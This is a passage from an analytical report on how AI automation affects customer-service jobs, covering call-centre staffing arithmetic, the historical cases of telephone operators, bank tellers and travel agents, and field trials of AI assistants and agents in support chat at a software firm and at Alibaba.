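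Reynolds' figures also show that automation saves a smaller share of staff at smaller call centres. They assume five-minute calls and a target of answering 80% within 20 seconds. A centre with 1,600 calls an hour needs 142 staff and one with 800 needs 74, so the larger centre could cut 48% of its staff if AI took half its calls. A centre with 200 calls an hour needs 21 staff and one with 100 needs 12, so the same automation would save 43%. The share saved keeps falling as centres get smaller, until no staff can be cut.

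Contact Center Pipeline's *5 special nuances in the math of small call centers* suggests that staff at one very small centre should aim to spend only 60% of their time on calls, with at least two people on duty so that one can go to the toilet. It advises managers to fill some of the remaining time with other work. Staff at such a centre already switch between answering questions and other tasks, so automation mainly gives them longer stretches for the other tasks.

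Law can also set a minimum. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect customers stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). This is much less strict than the telephone industry's usual target of answering 80% of calls within 20 seconds, and small companies may be able to avoid a night shift by calling customers back. The law will probably protect few jobs at large call centres, but it makes a service with no staff harder to run.

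Minimum staffing protects a job only as long as the employer keeps the desk. With *β* = 1, ten separate telephone desks, each with enough work for two people, need four staff apiece, or 40 in total. One shared desk with the same total work needs 25, so combining the desks eliminates 15 jobs without any AI. If AI takes over the local questions that used to require someone on site, it may make the desks easier to combine.

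### Tasks that depend on each other

The staffing formula adds up minutes as if each contact were independent of the worker's other duties. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, model jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others, so one badly done task can spoil the whole result. For example, a friendly welcome at a hotel does not make up for giving the guest the wrong room.

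Suppose a hotel clerk divides her day equally between check-in, payments, questions and complaints. The quality of each task is proportional to the time she spends on it, and her output is the product of the four qualities. If each quality starts at 1, her output is also 1. A machine then takes over the questions, with a quality of 0.8. The clerk has a third more time for each of her other tasks, so their quality rises to 1.33. Total output is now 0.8 × 1.33³, or about 1.9, so the service has improved even though the machine answers questions less well than she did.

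More generally, if a machine takes over *k* of *n* equal tasks, output rises when

*q* > ((*n* − *k*)/*n*)^((*n* − *k*)/*k*)

where *q* is the quality of the machine's work relative to the worker's before automation. For the hotel clerk, any *q* above 0.42 is enough. This "focus effect" can raise wages because the worker's remaining time becomes more valuable.

The assumption that quality keeps rising with the time spent on each customer is too optimistic for information work. A guest with a complaint may benefit if the clerk can listen for longer, but a guest who only wants a key does not. Better service also doesn't necessarily create more jobs, because the hotel might fill a few more rooms and still need the same number of clerks.

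The O-ring account also suggests that jobs with fewer tasks are more vulnerable to automation. As aleximas points out, a worker with 20 tasks still has 19 after a machine takes over one, while a worker with a single task loses the job. Employers therefore have a stronger incentive to pay for automation when it takes over the last task keeping someone on the payroll. The essay's examples are lorry drivers and warehouse workers. By the same argument, a call-centre worker who only takes account enquiries is more vulnerable than a receptionist who also checks in visitors and orders supplies.

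A commenter on the essay adds that workers in O-ring jobs might become more and more valuable until they are suddenly not needed. Gans and Goldfarb likewise find that employers may have to automate several tasks at once rather than one after another. If they are right, steady employment during partial automation is poor evidence that a job is safe.

The order of tasks also affects how much of a job AI does. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) found that the steps AI carries out tend to be next to each other, and that AI does less of a job when the steps it could do are scattered. An AI agent can complete a whole refund because the steps follow directly from one another. But a receptionist may answer a question between signing for a parcel and printing a visitor's badge, and handing just that question to an AI can take more effort than answering it.

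### Enquiries that bypass the desk

Customers can also automate an enquiry themselves by asking a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March 2026 and found that they were about three times as likely to use these outside tools for a customer-service problem as to use the company's own chatbot. Use of the outside tools had nearly doubled in a year, while use of company chatbots had not changed significantly since 2022.

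If outside chatbots answered 2,000 of the invented call centre's simple contacts, the centre would need 140 staff instead of 160 before it bought any AI of its own. Its own AI agent would then cut 25 posts rather than 37, because many of the easiest questions would already have gone. The company might well attribute the first 20 lost posts to falling demand, although outside chatbots had taken over the work.

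Gartner's survey counts customers who use tools such as ChatGPT, but some of them still call the company afterwards, so the actual reduction in calls is unknown. Gartner notes that customers still contact the company for transactions, information about their own account and more complex problems. Staff are therefore left with much the same mix of work as when a company's own chatbot is successful.

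Chatbots can also create contacts for staff to handle. Edaily's *챗GPT는 아니라던데?* ("But ChatGPT says otherwise", 2026) describes an official at a Seoul community centre who rejected a resident's subsidy application because the documents were incomplete. The resident disputed the decision by citing an AI chatbot's answer, so the official had to deal with that answer as well as the application.

Personal AI agents contact the company for the customer. Grok Bot phones businesses, negotiates bills and books appointments for paying subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). In South Korea, a service called Pickle calls customer-service lines to ask a question the user has typed, then sends the user a summary of the call.

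An Se-jun (2026) reports in *고객님, AI세요?* ("Customer, are you an AI?") that South Korea's three mobile networks and the internet company Naver have restricted calls from customers' AI agents. The companies can't easily check what the customer has authorised the agent to do. Some agents also repeat questions or ask unnecessary ones, which delays other callers. Staff may still answer an agent's general questions, but if the matter requires an identity check, they ring the account holder, so one enquiry involves two calls.

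Kishan Chetan, who runs customer-service software at Salesforce, predicts that personal AI agents will generate more contacts than they prevent. He argues that a person might ask about a late order once, while an agent can call every few hours until the order ships. Rijo (2026) points out in *Salesforce says personal AI agents will add call center traffic* that Chetan gives no call figures, survey or date, and that Salesforce sells the AI agents he recommends for handling the calls. Chetan himself says that most personal agents' work so far doesn't require a phone call.

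His mechanism is still plausible. Waiting on hold takes up people's time, which discourages unnecessary calls, but this limit doesn't apply to software. If 200 of the invented centre's 10,000 daily contacts came from software agents that called six times instead of once, there would be 1,000 extra simple calls a day. The centre would need ten more people to answer them all with human staff. If the company's AI agent answered them with its usual 70% success rate, about four more people would be enough. A large increase in automated calls would therefore create some work for people, but it would also give the employer another reason to have AI answer calls first.

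### Conditions for each outcome

Automation displaces jobs when work per contact falls faster than contacts grow, the team is large enough for the saving to add up to whole posts, and the employer uses that saving to cut wage costs. A large call centre can easily meet all three conditions, and it can cut posts without dismissing anyone. If staff left the invented company at 11% a year, the rate at which American receptionists leave their occupation, and it replaced none of them, it would shrink from 160 to 123 people in a little over two years.

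Staff can move to other tasks only if their employer has a reason to keep them and enough other useful work for them. A small museum has a reason because somebody must be at the entrance, and that person can also sell tickets or catalogue donations. In the hypothetical call centre, automated answers free 15,000 minutes a day, the working time of 37 or 38 people. The manager would have to find that much other work and consider it worth the wages, which is more likely if the company was already short of staff or demand is growing quickly.

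A role can change without anyone deciding to change it. At the invented call centre, complex contacts rise from 40% to 69% of those that people handle, even if the job description stays the same. The 123 remaining workers therefore have a different job, so displacement and role change occur together. In a small mixed role, the change may be only a few extra hours of filing.

Employers can also redesign jobs deliberately. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) used 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 to estimate how much of the advertised work generative AI could speed up. This share fell from the third quarter of 2023 onwards. They attribute 52% of the fall to employers advertising a different mix of jobs, 39.5% to different tasks within the same kinds of jobs, and the rest to the two changes in combination.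 The advertisements cover the whole economy, not just service work, and the calculation doesn't establish that AI caused either change. Because the advertisements describe what employers want from recruits, they can't show whether existing staff have moved to other tasks.

Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that when a firm redraws the boundaries between jobs, it can keep a top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. On a support desk, the person who handles difficult complaints might stay and also take over the cases the AI agent fails to handle. The company would then no longer need the junior colleague who used to answer the simple questions.

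## What earlier automation did to telephone operators, bank tellers and travel agents

Telephone operators, bank tellers and travel agents all lost a central task to machines long before language models existed. Enough time has passed to see the effects on their jobs, which differed considerably across the three occupations. For operators, researchers have carefully compared places that automated with places that had not yet done so. Such comparisons are still rare for AI.

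### Telephone operators

In 1920 an operator connected almost every American telephone call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. About 2% of working women did this job, and AT&T, the main telephone company, was one of the country's largest employers. Mechanical switching let customers connect local calls themselves with a rotary dial. Turning the dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange until the two lines connected. Operators still handled long-distance calls and emergencies, and still answered requests for information.

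*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses the fact that AT&T's regional companies converted cities to dialling at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross dated the conversions from company records and thousands of newspaper articles, then used full census returns from 1910 to 1940 to compare 261 converted cities with about 2,600 others. They included only cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, because cities that small usually converted all at once.

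The number of young operators in a city fell by 50 to 80% immediately after the switch. "Young" here means white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, who did most of this work. (AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940.)

Feigenbaum and Gross linked about 27,500 operators to the next census, using family trees on a genealogy website to trace women who had changed their names on marriage. They compared the operators with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhoods. Ten years on, operators in converted cities were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a drop of about a third. They were only one point more likely to have a different job in the telephone industry, so the companies moved few of them to other work for long. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among women who still worked, conversion raised the chance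 of having moved to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points.

The paper cites a 1933 government survey which found that, of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 were working for the telephone company again a year after losing their jobs and 33 had jobs elsewhere, including in shops, offices and factories. Many had been unemployed in between and earned less afterwards.

Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. The share of them in work did not measurably change, although the estimate isn't precise enough to rule out a small fall. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share working in restaurants rose by 0.8. The youngest mostly went into restaurant work, which paid less.

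Cheaper telephone calls can't explain these new jobs, because telephone companies usually asked for higher rates when they installed dials. Feigenbaum and Gross also estimate that dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone per year. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that had never employed secretaries before, which looks like reinstatement rather than a productivity effect. Reinstatement depended on a healthy local economy. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after the switch to dialling.

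National figures for the occupation hide most of this:

| Year | Operators at telephone companies | Operators at other employers | Young, white, American-born women as a share of telephone-company operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 2,400 | 72% |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 5,700 | 69% |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 22,800 | 59% |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 41,200 | 28% |

The number of telephone operators rose throughout the 1920s because the network grew so fast, even though 32% of the telephones in AT&T's system had dials by 1930. Hotels, hospitals and large firms also hired operators for their own switchboards. In 1940 there were only about 5% fewer operators in total than in 1930, but the number of young women at telephone company switchboards had fallen from about 108,000 to 42,000. The calls that still needed an operator were harder, so the companies wanted experienced staff, and a common first job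 for girls leaving school had largely disappeared. Total employment doesn't reflect this change or the older women who lost their careers.

### Bank tellers

Cash machines took over another narrow pair of tasks, paying out money and accepting deposits. American banks began installing them in the 1970s and bought them much faster from the mid-1990s, yet the number of tellers did not fall. *Toil and Technology*, by the economist James Bessen (2015), gives the standard explanation. The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, which made branches cheaper to run. Banks competing for customers therefore opened more of them, 43% more in urban areas. Tellers handled less cash and spent more time building relationships with customers, especially small businesses, and selling them financial products.

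The new branches did not quite make up for the tellers lost at each one. With 13 tellers per branch in place of 20, banks needed 54% more branches to employ the same number, and 43% more leaves about 7% fewer urban tellers. That is still a small loss for a machine that cut a branch's staff by a third. It is less clear how much of the branch growth the machines caused. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan (2025), in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, attribute the long expansion of branches to deregulation, which led to a wave of bank mergers in the 1980s and 1990s. If banks would have opened many of those branches anyway, cash machines eliminated more teller jobs than the totals suggest. Bessen has no equivalent of Lowell, a similar place without the machines, with which to test this.

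The expansion ended around 2010, when the country had more than 90,000 bank branches. By 2023 about 20,000 had gone, with over 4,000 closures in 2020. Narayanan and colleagues found that banks were most likely to close branches where customers readily moved their savings for better interest rates. These customers tend to be younger and better educated, and were quick to adopt mobile banking.

Bank teller jobs declined as branches closed. There were 502,700 tellers in 2016, according to an old Bureau of Labor Statistics profile reproduced by CareerPlanner, and the bureau then expected an 8% fall over ten years. Bankrate (2019) reported that the number had already fallen by that much a year after the forecast. By 2025 there were 339,200 tellers, about a third fewer than in 2016, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* profile projects a further 13% decline by 2035.

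The essayist David Oks concludes that bank tellers kept their jobs when cash machines arrived but lost them to smartphones. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), he argues that "paradigm replacement, not task automation" displaces workers. Cash machines did one of the teller's tasks in banks that still depended on branches, whereas smartphones gave customers little reason to visit a branch.

Oks is right that the optimistic version stops too early, but he separates the effects of the cash machine and the phone too neatly. At JPMorgan Chase, tellers handled 90% of deposits in 2007 and 42% in 2014, according to Business Insider's *Bye bye, bank tellers*. Over the same years, the share made at cash machines rose from 10% to 48%, while mobile deposits reached only 10%. At that bank, cash machines replaced tellers for far more deposits than phones did. The bank had a strong reason to encourage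 the change, since a deposit cost it 65 cents with a teller, 8 cents at a machine and 3 cents by phone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects improved machines, which can issue cards and detect forged notes, to further reduce the number of tellers per branch.

"Relationship banking" seems to have changed the remaining tellers' jobs less than Bessen's account implies. The bureau's list of duties still begins with counting the cash drawer, and tellers refer customers who want a loan or a savings product to someone else. Tellers' median pay was $43,030 in May 2025, about $8,000 below the median for all workers.

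Much of the loss has probably fallen on people who would have become tellers but were never hired. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller employment has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010, but job postings by almost two-thirds. None of these sources tracks individual tellers as Feigenbaum and Gross tracked operators, so it isn't known how many left willingly or what they earned next.

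### Travel agents

Of the three jobs, the travel agent's was the closest to purely providing information. Someone who wanted to fly from Denver to Rome asked an agent, who could use a reservation system that covered several airlines. The agent looked up fares and timetables, explained the choices and made the booking. Travel websites let customers search and book for themselves, without any need for a machine that could hold a conversation. Customers entered their dates in a search form, compared prices and paid without contacting an agency.

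American travel agencies had 191,600 jobs at their peak in 1997 and 92,600 in 2010, a fall of 52%, according to FRED's *Employment for Administrative and Support and Waste Management and Remediation Services*, a government series that covers everyone who works in these businesses. The decline was anything but steady:

| Period | Change in travel agency jobs |
|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | −52,300 |
| 2003–2008 | −11,800 |
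| 2008–2010 | −28,500 |
| 2010–2019 | +14,400 |
| 2019–2021 | −38,100 |
| 2021–2025 | +24,900 |

About four-fifths of the loss between 1997 and 2010 came in two short periods, around the attacks of September 2001 and during the financial crisis, which makes it difficult to separate the web's effect from that of these shocks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that travel agencies' output fell by 13.1% in 2001 and hours worked by 7.0%. In 2002 output barely changed, but hours fell by another 13.2%. Over both years output fell by 13% and hours by 19%, so lost business could account for roughly two-thirds of the reduction in hours if the two moved in proportion. The rest of the reduction reflects agencies needing less labour for each sale. Online-only firms, which had no local offices to staff, were gaining market share at the time. Some of the lost business had presumably gone to the web.

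Airlines also stopped paying travel agencies a flat commission, according to the careers publisher Vault, so an agency could lose income even on the tickets it still sold. The web probably contributed to this change too, because an airline that can sell directly to travellers has less need to pay an agency to do it.

The size of the fall in travel agents' jobs also depends on the end year. Perk's *How online booking has changed the travel agent landscape* (2023) gives a drop of about 70% between 2000 and 2021, but employment was at its pandemic low in 2021. Travel agencies have since regained about two-thirds of the jobs they lost after 2019.

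Unlike cheaper bank branches, which increased demand for tellers, cheaper travel booking created no new demand for agents. In 2005, agents' jobs were disappearing even though forecasters expected the overall travel market to keep growing, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Travel agents find routes to survival*. Customers booked routine trips online, such as a yearly flight to a grandmother's house, but still went to agents for trips they didn't know how to plan. Some online agencies also began offering live agents for bookings.

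That is still roughly what agents sell. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Travel Agents* profile describes advice on unusual destinations, personalised itineraries and help when a journey goes wrong. Many agents specialise in one region, in adventure travel or in groups such as students, and others arrange trips for companies. Their median pay is $50,160, almost the same as for all workers. The bureau counted 61,500 travel agents in 2025 and expects the number to stay flat until 2035, but warns that AI tools for planning and booking may limit demand.

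As with tellers, the sources describe the remaining agents better than those who left. Data USA's *Travel agents* puts their average age in 2024 at 50.4 and the share of women at 80%. The average age could be that high because agencies hire few beginners, though they may also attract people looking for a second career.

### How far the cases transfer

People still often compare AI's effect on jobs to the ATM's effect on bank tellers. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, describes AI's effect as still being in "an ATM phase". The comparison is not especially reassuring, because the number of tellers held up for decades while ATMs did part of their work, but after 2010 it fell by a third in nine years.

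Each of the earlier machines also did a narrow range of tasks. A dial couldn't tell a caller which number to ring, and a cash machine couldn't explain a bank charge. This left an obvious set of tasks for people, often the talking. Bessen mentions that when companies automated their telephone systems, they employed fewer switchboard operators but more receptionists, who took over the conversations. A language model can handle the conversation and the search and, as an AI agent, the booking or refund. It can do this for a bank, a hotel and a library at once, so workers who move from one kind of enquiry to another may find the same software in use there.

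Bessen was optimistic in 2015 partly because of limits on what machines could do, and those limits have since shifted. He thought people would still have to reassure customers and work out what they need, and wrote that computer scientists did not expect machines to gain these abilities soon. He also said that the pattern of the previous three decades might be about to change.

Feigenbaum and Gross give reasons the operators' case might exaggerate the danger from AI. Mechanical switching only replaced labour, whereas AI also helps people do their work. When a city converted to mechanical switching, most of its operator jobs disappeared within minutes. They expect most of the jobs threatened today to disappear more slowly, which gives young people time to choose other careers. The scale is comparable, though, because the share of women's jobs exposed to mechanical switching was similar to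 the share of today's American workforce in customer service.

Conversational AI may spread faster than automatic telephone switching did. Each telephone exchange needed two or three years of preparation, new equipment and a dial in every home, and the last part of AT&T's network did not convert until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, count nearly a century from the invention of automatic switching to the end of the conversion. An AI agent runs on telephones and computers that customers already own, and its supplier can improve it for every client at the same time. Connecting it to an old booking system may still take a company many months.

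Gradual automation might displace fewer existing staff than the change to dial telephones did. A manual exchange needed its operators until the day it switched to dial, but a call centre can automate one type of enquiry at a time and leave posts empty as people resign. The job losses would then affect people looking for a first job rather than people like the older operators.

Those newcomers may also have fewer other jobs to turn to. Would-be operators became typists and secretaries because office work was expanding into new industries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now expects office and administrative jobs to shrink, and language models can do much of the typing and correspondence. New kinds of work may well appear, as they did in the 1920s, but the occupations that absorbed displaced switchboard workers are unlikely to do so again.

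## Customer service chat: AI as assistant and AI as first responder

Companies use language models in customer service chat in two ways. An AI assistant suggests a reply to a worker, who decides whether to send it. Every contact still needs a person, so the employer saves labour only if people work faster. An AI agent answers the customer directly and can handle whole contacts without a worker, but a worker has to take over the ones it can't finish.

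Companies have tested both designs with real customers by giving the software to some workers before others. These trials are good evidence of how the software changes support workers' daily work, but much weaker evidence of how it affects the number of jobs, because none measured how many workers the employer needed afterward.

### An early assistant in technical support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is the best-known study and the one with the oldest technology. It analysed data on 5,172 support workers at a large American company that sells software to small businesses. The company introduced an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3 mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, about two years before ChatGPT. Most of the workers were in the Philippines. They answered American business owners' questions about payroll, taxes and logins in chats that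 averaged about 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what was wrong.

The supplier trained the assistant on past conversations labelled with how long they took and whether the worker solved the problem, and gave extra weight to conversations by the best workers. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. Workers could ignore both, and on average they followed 38% of the suggestions.

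The company couldn't give everyone the assistant at once because the budget was limited and two of the supplier's employees ran all the three-hour training sessions. Members of the same team therefore got access at different times. The average share of a team with the assistant rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how each worker's output changed after getting the assistant with the output of workers who didn't have it yet. Managers chose who got it first, so this was not a randomised experiment. A randomised pilot with about 50 workers gave similar results, but the researchers had no data on its control group, so they compared the pilot workers with everyone else.

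The assistant raised the number of problems a worker solved per hour by 15%, from an average of 1.97 to about 2.27. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and workers handled more of them at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved barely changed. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's 2023 working paper reported a gain of nearly 14%, so both numbers appear in discussions of the study.

Almost all the gain went to weaker and newer workers. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before and saw their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fall slightly. New recruits with the assistant performed as well after two months as those without it did after more than six. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant passed on the habits of the best workers, who therefore had little to learn from it themselves.

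Some of the improvement seems to have come from workers learning. When the assistant broke down, workers who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than before they got it. This was true only of those who had followed its suggestions closely from the start. Breakdowns were rare, so these estimates are imprecise.

The assistant saved the most time on moderately unusual problems, where chats became 14% shorter, compared with about 10% for the most common ones. Even a novice knows how to reset a password, but a question about deducting child support from an employee's wages comes up too rarely for most workers to remember the answer, though often enough for the software to have examples.

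Among workers with less than six months in the job, the assistant was associated with a drop in attrition of about 10 percentage points, from 25%. Customers were also more polite to workers who had the assistant, and asked for a manager about a quarter less often. Brynjolfsson and colleagues are more cautious about the attrition result than the productivity result, because the company may have given the assistant first to workers it expected to stay.

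If the effect is real, it has mixed consequences for jobs. The study cites industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre workers leave each year and that replacing one costs $10,000 to $20,000 in the United States. An employer that keeps more of its recruits therefore saves money without cutting jobs. But because fewer workers leave, an employer that wants a smaller team has to wait longer or dismiss people.

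Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company could have solved the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work. In the invented call centre with 160 staff, that is about 19 posts. They had no data on whether the company made such a cut, what it paid, or whom it hired afterwards. They also note that customers might ask for more help if the service improved. Managers told them that workers may have earned larger bonuses at first, but that companies commonly raise targets once too many people meet them. One manager said some contact centres were already giving skilled workers the new task of reviewing the AI's suggestions and writing better ones.

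A later study of a different company also found that newcomers gained most. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises a year-long trial by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas, with 138 workers and more than 250,000 conversations. Workers with an AI assistant replied 22% faster on average, and the researchers estimate that a worker on their first day would reply about 70% faster with it. The assistant was worth nearly five months of experience. The company gave workers access on many dates, and in the study's *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* the researchers test whether workers' characteristics predicted how early they got it.

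### Alibaba's assistant

The Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba chose workers at random for its trial of an AI assistant on its shopping site Taobao from 23 January to 19 February 2024. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026; latest version November 2026) analysed the results for 5,940 workers with less than a year in the job, 2,895 of whom had the assistant.

The work was much quicker than technical support for business software. Customers wanted refunds, exchanges or repairs, and had already tried a chatbot without success. A chat with a worker lasted just under eight minutes on average, and workers usually had two or three open at once. At the start of a chat, the assistant wrote a diagnosis of the problem and a proposed solution. The worker could send either with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

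Access to the assistant cut the time to identify the problem by 7.9%, but it shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%, or about five seconds. Customers' ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change, and was 38% across the trial data.

One reason for the small effects is that workers used the assistant in only 21.5% of their chats, and 17.9% of those who had it never used it at all. Ni and colleagues therefore also estimate the effect of using it. They can't simply compare chats with and without AI suggestions, because weaker workers used it more. Instead they divide the effect of access, which Alibaba assigned at random, by the extra use that access produced:

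effect of use = effect of access ÷ increase in use

Dividing 0.042 by 0.228 gives an effect on ratings of about 0.18 points for a worker who goes from never using the assistant to using it in every chat. The same method gives chats that are about 4% shorter. The method assumes that the assistant has no effect on workers who ignore it, which is consistent with the finding that workers who never used it showed no significant change.

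By this estimate, repeat contacts would stay the same even with full use of the assistant. Ni and colleagues attribute this to Alibaba's rules on what workers may offer, which did not change during the trial. The assistant could help a worker explain a refusal quickly and politely, but the customer still had no refund. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, Zhang and Narayandas similarly found that workers replied faster to repeat complaints but customers' mood barely improved, because the complaints usually came from a recurring fault in the company's operations, such as late deliveries.

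Customers also wrote shorter messages, sent fewer pictures and more often agreed with what the worker had written. This continued at the end of the chat, after the assistant had stopped making suggestions, and workers replied faster then too. A good diagnosis in the first minute seems to have made the rest of the conversation easier for both sides.

### Why the best workers did worse

Ni and colleagues sorted the workers into fifths by their ratings in the four weeks before the trial. The averages in the last column are for workers who had the assistant.

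| Earlier ratings | Chats in which they used the assistant | Effect of access on chat length | Effect of access on rating | Average rating before and during the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39% | −5.7% | +0.81 | 2.18 → 2.98 |
| Second | 25% | No clear change | +0.19 | 2.88 → 3.15 |
| Third | 22% | −2.3% | +0.08 | 3.27 → 3.41 |
| Fourth | 18% | No clear change | No clear change | 3.64 → 3.67 |
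| Highest fifth | 18% | No clear change | −0.28 | 4.01 → 3.85 |

For the highest fifth of workers, the share of dissatisfied customers rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of customers who came back within three days rose by 0.9 points. These workers still had the best ratings, but by a smaller margin.

Ni and colleagues offer workflow disruption as the explanation. Suppose a worker has three chats open. The assistant suggests a diagnosis in the first, so she sends it and turns to the second, where a new customer and another suggestion are waiting. Meanwhile, the first customer answers and gets no reply. The worker starts more chats promptly, but each customer waits longer for her later replies.

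The logs of the highest fifth fit this account. With full use of the assistant, the estimated time they spent away from a chat rose by about 27%, and in half of these absences they had switched to a chat at the opening stage, where the assistant works. They took 9% longer to reply over the whole chat and 19% longer near the end. The share of customers who returned within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points, while later returns did not clearly change. These customers may well have given up on a slow conversation and started a new one.

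Other explanations fit less well. The best workers handled a similar mix of problems to other workers and got equally accurate diagnoses. They used the assistant less than weaker workers did, so overreliance is unlikely. They didn't spend longer deciding whether to accept its suggestions, and they had no more chats open than equally good workers without the assistant. Still, Ni and colleagues say only that their evidence is consistent with disruption, and the overall increase in time away is only weakly significant.

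Regression to the mean may also have exaggerated the pattern in the table. A worker who gets unusually angry customers in January will probably have better ratings in February with or without AI, and one who has an easy January will probably have worse ratings. Removing this effect requires comparing low-rated workers who had the assistant with low-rated workers who didn't, over the same weeks. Ni and colleagues describe their estimates that way, but the controls they list adjust for each worker and each day, with no separate adjustment for how each fifth of workers would have changed anyway.

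The estimates also follow the raw changes closely. In the lowest fifth, ratings rose by 0.80, and the estimated effect of access is 0.81. The estimate for full use is 2.1 points, which would take these workers from among the worst on Taobao to well above its best. The general direction is more believable than the size, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found slightly lower quality among the best workers and no strong sign of this statistical effect when they checked for it.

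An employer could avoid the problem by letting its best workers turn off the assistant, but Alibaba gave the assistant to everyone the day after the trial ended.

### An AI agent that answers first

A few months later, Alibaba tested an AI agent on the same site. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed 680,676 chats handled by 647 workers in August 2024. For the first two weeks, people handled every chat. From 15 to 31 August, 302 randomly chosen workers had the AI agent and the other 345 continued without it.

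Software first checked whether each chat was eligible for the AI agent. Only chats about standardised problems were eligible, and these made up 5.8% of all chats. In an eligible chat, the agent looked at the customer's order and earlier messages to identify the problem, asked questions to narrow it down and then followed Alibaba's standard procedure for that problem. A worker was responsible for each of these chats and could watch it on a separate screen while handling other customers.

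A chat could pass from the AI agent to the worker in three ways. One monitoring program could transfer it if the customer seemed frustrated or seemed to doubt the agent's competence. Another could transfer it if the conversation moved to something outside the agent's abilities. The worker could also take over without waiting for a warning. Once the worker had taken over, they had to finish the chat.

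Eligible chats became 16.8% shorter for workers with the AI agent, but customers rated these chats 0.412 points lower. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within a week did not change significantly, although it rose by 2.5 percentage points in a version of the analysis that used hourly data.

Human workers finished most of the chats that the AI agent started. Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of these chats with similar ones that workers without the agent had handled from start to finish. They matched on factors including the type of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's past performance.

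| How the chat ended | Share of the agent's chats | Chat length, as published | Chat length, converted | Customers returning within a week | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation for technical reasons | 44.1% | +19.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| AI agent finished it | 35.0% | −64.6% | −48% | No clear change | −0.858 |
| Worker chose to take over | 12.3% | +9.5% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
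| Escalation for emotional reasons | 8.6% | +40.8% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |

The table has two columns for length because Wang and colleagues publish differences in logarithms as if they were percentages. The two are nearly the same for small changes, but this change was large. Read as a percentage, the published figure would make the chats that the agent finished about a third as long as a person's, when they were about half as long.

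About 5.8% of chats were eligible for the agent, and it finished 35% of those, or about 2% of all chats. The mix of problems in each group suggests that it finished about 46% of eligible chats about payments but only 8% of those about after-sales problems such as returns. After-sales problems made up nearly half of what customers asked Taobao's workers about.

### What happened after a handover

Technical escalations went well. Customers waited longer than in chats handled entirely by a person, but they gave the same ratings and were no more likely to return. In an example from the paper, a customer had paid 653 for an order but was refunded only 598. The AI agent checked the order, saw that the refund had gone through and told the customer there was no problem. The worker who took over found that the refund had left out a service fee and arranged to return the rest, and the customer thanked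 the worker.

Emotional escalations went badly on every measure. Wang and colleagues argue that workers tried less hard when the customer was already angry. After taking over, workers sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation. They asked fewer questions, offered less complete solutions and took the initiative less often, though they showed as much empathy. Wang and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, in which people give up after learning that effort makes no difference. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers know how hard it is to turn a bad experience around.

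The differences in effort are fairly small, and the table probably overstates the harm that the AI agent did in these chats. The researchers matched chats on how they began but grouped the agent's chats by how they went. As a result, the emotional group contains only customers who became frustrated, while the matched group contains everyone who began in a similar mood, most of whom may have stayed calm. Some of the frustrated customers would have become angry with a person too.

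This problem also affects the comparison with workers who chose to take over. They usually did so earlier, while the customer was still fairly calm, and the results were better. Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention helps, which is plausible, but workers may also have picked the chats they thought they could save.

Selection should instead favor the chats that the AI agent finished, because they went smoothly enough that nobody stepped in. Customers still rated them 0.858 points lower than chats handled by a person. When each type of chat is weighted by its share, the chats that the agent finished account for about two-thirds of the overall fall in ratings, and emotional escalations account for less than a fifth. Better timing of handovers would therefore leave most of the fall in place.

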